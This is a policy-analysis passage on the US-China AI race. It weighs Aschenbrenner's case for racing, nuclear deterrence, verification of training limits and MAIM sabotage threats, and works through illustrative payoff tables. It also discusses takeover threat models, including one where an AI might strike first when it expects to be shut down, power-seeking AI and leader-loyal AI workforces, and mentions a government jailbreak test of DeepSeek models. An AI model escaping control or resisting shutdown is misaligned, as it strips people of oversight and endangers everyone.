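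Amodei's change of mind suggests that fear of China does not by itself determine whether developers loosen safeguards. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. In 2026 he asked for a slowdown, although he still thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Amodei's view of the other danger, that people will lose control of AI, seems to be what changed. A developer can greatly fear a rival and still add safeguards if it comes to fear its own technology more.

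### China by the same test

Trump told Douthat that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He had earlier told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. Xi's power over Chinese companies is a kind of control, but China also has written rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on security assessments, algorithm registration and "core socialist values". Rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026.

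Most of these rules protect users or the Communist Party's control of speech. They would do less to prevent a frontier model from escaping human control, although a Chinese standards committee discussed that risk in voluntary guidance published in September 2025. So Trump would have a better case if he said that China has few binding rules against the most serious dangers, though the United States doesn't have many either.

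China softened its 2023 rules on generative AI before they took effect. The first draft would have required companies to get advance approval for all such services and to ensure that their models' output was true and accurate. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters called it "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

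The timing is consistent with fear of the United States. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months before, and Washington had imposed its chip controls the previous October. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concedes that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because the government debates such rules behind closed doors. Beijing could also have wanted economic growth, or have noticed that the draft was unworkable. No developer can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true, so enforcing the accuracy rule might have shut down the industry.

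Public opinion may also make it easier for China to regulate AI lightly. In an Edelman poll published in November 2025, 87 per cent of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States, according to IBTimes UK. Respondents in China may have answered cautiously because the country punishes dissent, but if the difference is even partly real, Chinese officials face less demand for restrictions than American officials do.

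Chinese diplomats have been more open about their suspicion of global limits. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress. At the British AI safety summit that November, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Beijing supports responsible development in principle but, according to Abiri, opposes any framework that might contain its own progress.

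Fear of the United States explains China's rejection of a global pause better than competition between Chinese companies does, because diplomats were speaking for the state. But it is hard to say what safeguard they blocked, since a binding limit would have failed even with China's support. Washington had also rejected a pause, and in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he totally rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). China also wants the economic benefits of better AI, which would give it a reason to refuse a pause even if it did not fear the United States.

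Chinese laboratories are even harder to judge. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models. Using a common technique for getting around safeguards, it got the most secure of them to comply with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models used for comparison. The agency was comparing a rival's products with those of its own country, and newer models may do better. Even if the result is right, it does not explain why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. The company had far less money and computing power than its American competitors, and it lets anyone download its models and remove the safeguards. Either fact could explain why it put little effort into safeguards, even if fear of the United States played no part.

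### Testing the effect of race talk

An experiment could test whether fear of a rival reduces support for safeguards, which speeches cannot show because speakers may cite the rival as an excuse. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups, ask everyone the same question about a safety rule, and mention a rival to only some groups. If those groups supported the rule less, mentioning the rival would have caused the difference.

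Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something similar in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly gave people a nationalist message, a warning about the risks of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. People who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with military investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. So talking about a race does not always make people favor competition. It depends on whether they are told that the danger is losing the race or the race itself. But Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety rules at home, and views of AI have probably changed a great deal since they ran the survey in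 2018.

Simulation games come closer to the choices that governments and companies face. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies, deciding what to build and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 games over four years and found that races tended to destabilise the game world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These findings rest on the experience of the people who ran the games. No comparison group played without a rival, so the study couldn't measure how much the rivalry itself increased risk-taking. The designers had also built the possibility of a race into the game.

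Polls suggest that talk of a race with China has not persuaded most Americans to accept fewer safeguards. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington. According to IBTimes UK, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was an important priority for the government. But all the respondents had lived through the same debate, so the poll cannot show whether support for safeguards would have been higher if nobody had mentioned China.

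A better experiment would test support for one specific rule, such as a six-month delay for outside testing before a company releases a frontier model. One group would read that a Chinese company was close behind, another that an American company was, and a third would read nothing about competitors. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a foreign rival reduces support for the rule more than a domestic one does. The participants should include officials and AI developers, because they decide whether to wait.

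## The argument for racing, premise by premise

The best-known case against waiting comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which *Against racing to AGI* describes as reportedly influential in American policy circles, urges the United States to compete fiercely to build superintelligence first. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". At its strongest, the case that he and later defenders make has five premises:

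1. Advanced AI may give whoever has it first a decisive advantage.
2. China will pursue it whatever the United States does.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than an American one.
4. A lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe.
5. Nobody can verify that a rival is holding back, so an agreement would bind only the honest side.

If all five premises are true, racing may be dangerous, but holding back could give a hostile government permanent control. The urgency comes from the first premise. Countries also compete over economic growth, but that contest has no finish line, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

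### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner expects countries with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't", a line that *The Manhattan Trap* quotes. Dominating China would require a way around its nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy American cities is too dangerous to conquer. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, disagree about much of the case for racing. One of them, James Fearon, doubts that AI could do either of the things needed to escape nuclear retaliation:

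- Destroy every weapon before launch. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. This takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. With invented numbers, an attack that needed 1,000 independent steps to work, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would succeed completely only about 37 per cent of the time. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys.
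- Stop every weapon after launch. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a country could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Economic growth would not solve the problem either. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from an American invasion.

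Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it gives little support to a plan that depends on defeating deterrence, because we know just as little about whether the owner of such an AI could control it.

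A smaller advantage could still matter. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He proposes making those forces harder to hit and their communications harder to cut, which does not require reaching superintelligence first.

The size of the lead matters too. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A lead of some months would probably bring dominance only if AI started improving itself very rapidly. The leader would also have to keep its models from being stolen. In 2025, people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means safety from the best-resourced states.

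### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the first premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country overpower another despite its nuclear weapons, a country that starts building it faces three dangers:

- War. A rival that understands what is coming has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The builder avoids a serious risk of this only if the rival doesn't understand, can't see the project, or thinks it can still win. If the rival doesn't understand, it has no reason to race either. Hiding so large a project is probably impossible. And if the rival thinks it can still win, the race is close and the builder may lose.
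- Loss of control. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped. AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, which is also when control is hardest.
- Tyranny at home. Whoever controlled the AI would have as much power over their own citizens as over foreigners.

A country has to get past all three to win anything worth having. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting past each, it would get past all three about half the time.

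Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, and add the risk of losing the race. They think a frightened government might let machines make nuclear decisions, especially if it was losing ground. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. They describe a security dilemma between people and AI, in which people might fear that an AI was about to escape and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

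The trap applies only to people who think the advantage would be decisive. Someone who wants the United States to stay generally ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman described as the dominant view in American politics in 2024, can reject that assumption. But that person also loses the main reason for hurrying, since a country could recover from coming second. Someone committed to racing has a better reply, which is that China may race anyway, so holding back would leave the United States with most of the same dangers and a greater chance of defeat. The argument then depends on whether China can be persuaded not to race.

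### Would a rival attack first?

Governments that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes launched preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. But the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during the four years when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but have doubts about this danger, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power for running a data centre. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to turn into war.

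Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the attacks that are hardest to deter are small ones. A missile strike on an American data centre would have an obvious author and could start a major war. Hacking a laboratory or corrupting an employee might have no obvious author, so a threat to retaliate would carry less weight. Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks:

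- Protect the target by hardening it, hiding it or spreading it out.
- Threaten to retaliate.
- Reassure the rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about the project.

These methods can interfere with one another. Openness may calm a rival but also shows it where to strike, and the forces needed for retaliation may frighten the rival. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in improving the ability to trace attacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, because a rival acts on what it believes. Dario Amodei did the opposite in 2024 when he wrote that democracies might use AI to gain lasting military superiority, an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official who took that seriously would have a reason to stop democracies from gaining such an advantage.

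### The case for arriving sooner

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could make war less likely. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. Once AGI arrives, it could help them avoid mistakes, perhaps by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Rivals that compared the results could at least agree on what a move was likely to cause.

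Her advice differs from Aschenbrenner's because she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure. She assumes that governments and companies can see roughly how large their rivals' projects are and how well their rivals' models do on tests. Without that openness, moving faster would shorten the uncertain period but make it more dangerous while it lasted. Yet moving faster may itself destroy that openness, because a race encourages secrecy. She recognises part of this problem when she says that a country that opened up alone might put itself at a disadvantage.

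Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another and do great harm before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. His forecast would leave little of the uncertain period to shorten. Under Kreps's forecast, ending that period ten years sooner could avoid many crises, but would also remove ten years in which to prepare.

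### Would China race anyway?

The evidence so far does not show that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that neither country behaved in 2025 as if it were in such a race. Governments put relatively little money into frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies let anyone download many of their best models.

A defender of racing can answer that intentions change, and that a country that waits for proof of a Chinese crash programme may find out too late to catch up. This objection is serious, but it supports preparation more than speed. The United States could protect its models from theft, watch for a sudden concentration of Chinese chips and plan for an emergency without dropping safeguards now.

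An American race could also cause China to race, making the fear of a Chinese race self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* argues that nobody has grounds to be certain that a rival will race whatever happens. It takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain.

Mueller also raises the possibility that China may be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. If so, racing would speed up China's progress too, and a slowdown at the American frontier would slow both countries. This would probably stop being true once Chinese companies could advance without learning from American models.

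### Would a Chinese victory be worse?

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk" of the technology. Rendall and colleagues agree that the fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, because a superintelligence could be very good at coercing and manipulating people.

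The premise can mean two things. One is that Americans would be worse off under Chinese domination than under their own government. That is hard to dispute, but a Chinese official could say the same about American domination, so it gives both countries a reason to race. The other is that an American victory would be better for the world. Believing this requires some confidence that the United States would use its power well and still be a democracy afterwards.

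A race makes both less certain. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the winner would have to work quickly and in secret, without public debate, and would then give a few people more power than elections and courts could check. Soldiers and officials can refuse a leader's orders, but a workforce of AI systems loyal to that leader might not refuse them. Fearon doubts that anyone could design a check that would make even his own government safe with such power.

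China's political system still matters to the comparison, because a country with independent courts and a free press has more ways to resist a takeover than one where a single party already controls both. But China should be compared with the United States as it would be after winning a secret race to superintelligence.

### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra safety work when AI begins to improve itself. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The formal models partly support him, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions, though it still has to choose to do so.

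Defenders of racing also say that safety research needs advanced AI. Methods that work on today's models may not work on much more capable ones, and AI may eventually do much of the research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated safety researcher and promised the team responsible a fifth of its computing power. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, never gave it that much.

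*Against racing to AGI* replies that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test showing that a model is too dangerous to release helps nobody if the company releases it anyway. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each model before a more capable one replaces it. Some of the necessary work, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement that removes the loser's reason to attack, has little to do with computers, so faster AI will not speed it up much.

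There is some evidence about how companies use their time. Brundage found that by 2025 they typically gave outsiders a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas in 2023 they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. The pauses of 2026 show only that developers will sometimes spend time on safety after something has gone wrong.

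How a country gets its lead also matters. A developer that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up some of the safety that the lead was supposed to provide. Better protection against theft preserves a lead without sacrificing safety, so Aschenbrenner's fourth premise is a stronger argument for security than for speed.

### Can anyone verify restraint?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain in more detail than Dodge and Hochberg did why they doubt inspections could work. They say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to search almost everywhere, and they would learn military and commercial secrets in the process.

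*The Manhattan Trap* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. It predicts that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy, two conditions under which verification has worked before. The two arguments are about different agreements, since a ban on AI in weapons would require inspectors to judge what countless programs are for, while a limit on the largest training runs would require them to watch a small number of enormous data centres. But a superintelligence project may not stay separate from the rest of the economy, because companies use the same data centres to train frontier models and to serve customers.

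Brundage's proposals for checking a limit on AI training rely on tracking chips. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations a second. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and what most of them have been used for, they can work out the maximum amount of computation the rest could have done.

Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and inspectors can account for all but 50,000 of a country's chips. If the missing chips can work together efficiently, the secret run would take at least 200 days, which gives inspectors time to find it. If better algorithms halved the computing needed, the run would take 100 days, and if inspectors also lost track of another 50,000 chips, it would take 50.

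The method has other weaknesses. A country can rent chips abroad, and devices that report what a chip is doing without revealing secrets still need development. Brundage notes that if China makes more of its own chips, two supply chains will be harder to track. American export controls have pushed China to do this, so a policy meant to preserve the American lead may make it harder to verify an agreement later.

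Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable rather than limiting AI as a whole. A cartel of leading countries and companies would require military systems to carry distinct hardware or other markers. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This would make some military AI easier to count, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

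### Threatening sabotage

In 2025, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different way to stop a race. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that might let its rival dominate it. The country would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If both sides expected this, neither would gain by trying to build superintelligence, and they would not need to trust each other.

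*Against racing to AGI* thinks the idea deserves study because it could buy time, but sees several ways for it to fail:

- Covert methods may stop working. If laboratories become very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missiles is left.
- Better algorithms will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, so there will be less to bomb.
- Both governments must already believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify an attack. A government that doesn't believe this may ignore the warning.
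- Each country would want AI that is good at defeating a powerful opponent, and such a system may be more inclined to seek power for itself.

Mueller and his RAND colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage by a country that is losing, because it may gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy better ones. The size and variety of the American AI industry would also make it hard to cripple, so a Chinese threat to do so might not be much of a deterrent.

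The nuclear comparison is weak on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A MAIM attack would come before the rival had done any harm, based on a guess about what was happening inside a building. If the guess was wrong, the attack could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

### What restraint would need

The argument for restraint also depends on verification, a rival that prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, and nobody else being able to keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* shows how its argument changes a country's choice by scoring the outcomes for that country, and only the order of the scores matters.

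| Outcome | Score if racing is as useful as its defenders think | Score after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but under its revised scores racing is never worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, the country does better by racing too. A cautious government would therefore still race. Restraint could be the better choice only if mutual restraint scored higher than winning alone, and the paper does argue that cooperation would bring extra benefits. If these raised the score for mutual restraint to 4, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

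Both governments would have to see the scores that way. China might, if it came to fear losing control of AI as much as it fears American domination. If it still saw proposed limits as a trap, inspections could catch cheating but would not make China want the deal.

Third parties are a smaller problem now than they will be later. *The Manhattan Trap* expects that only a rich state with its own AI industry could build superintelligence first. An American-Chinese agreement could therefore cover most of the danger if it bound companies in both countries. The two could deny advanced chips to anyone who refused to join, or require chips with a remote off switch. These controls would become less effective as algorithms improved, so a pause of several years looks much more practical than a permanent ban. Few detailed proposals exist for punishing a major power that cheats.

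Countries can share safety research without meeting any of these conditions. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI might also make it more useful, so sharing them could help a rival compete. But the United States could benefit from safer Chinese AI without trusting China.

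### Facts and values

Most of these disagreements are about facts, though some may stay unsettled until it is too late to matter.

| Question | Type | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence? | Fact | Exercises in which AI tries to find a country's own submarines and launchers |
| Would China race if the United States did not? | Fact | Its response to a small, reversible American step |
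| Could inspectors find a secret training run? | Fact | Trials in which one team hides chips and another looks for them |
| How much worse is defeat than a greater risk of losing control? | Value | No experiment |
| Should a government count foreigners' lives as much as its own citizens'? | Value | No experiment |

An invented example shows how facts and values combine. Suppose that if the United States holds back, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, and each country is equally likely to win if there is no catastrophe. If the United States races, the chance of catastrophe rises to 15 per cent, but it wins 80 per cent of the time when there is no catastrophe. If its racing makes China race too, its chance of winning falls from 80 to 60 per cent. An American victory is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0.

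| Value of a Chinese victory | Hold back | Race, and China does not react | Race, and China races too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 68 | 51 |
| 50 | 71 | 77 | 68 |
| 80 | 86 | 82 | 78 |

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should race regardless of how China would react, and someone who values it at 80 should hold back regardless. Only someone whose valuation falls between these needs to know how China would react. Evidence about Chinese intentions may therefore not change the minds of the people who argue most about those intentions, even if they all accept the evidence.
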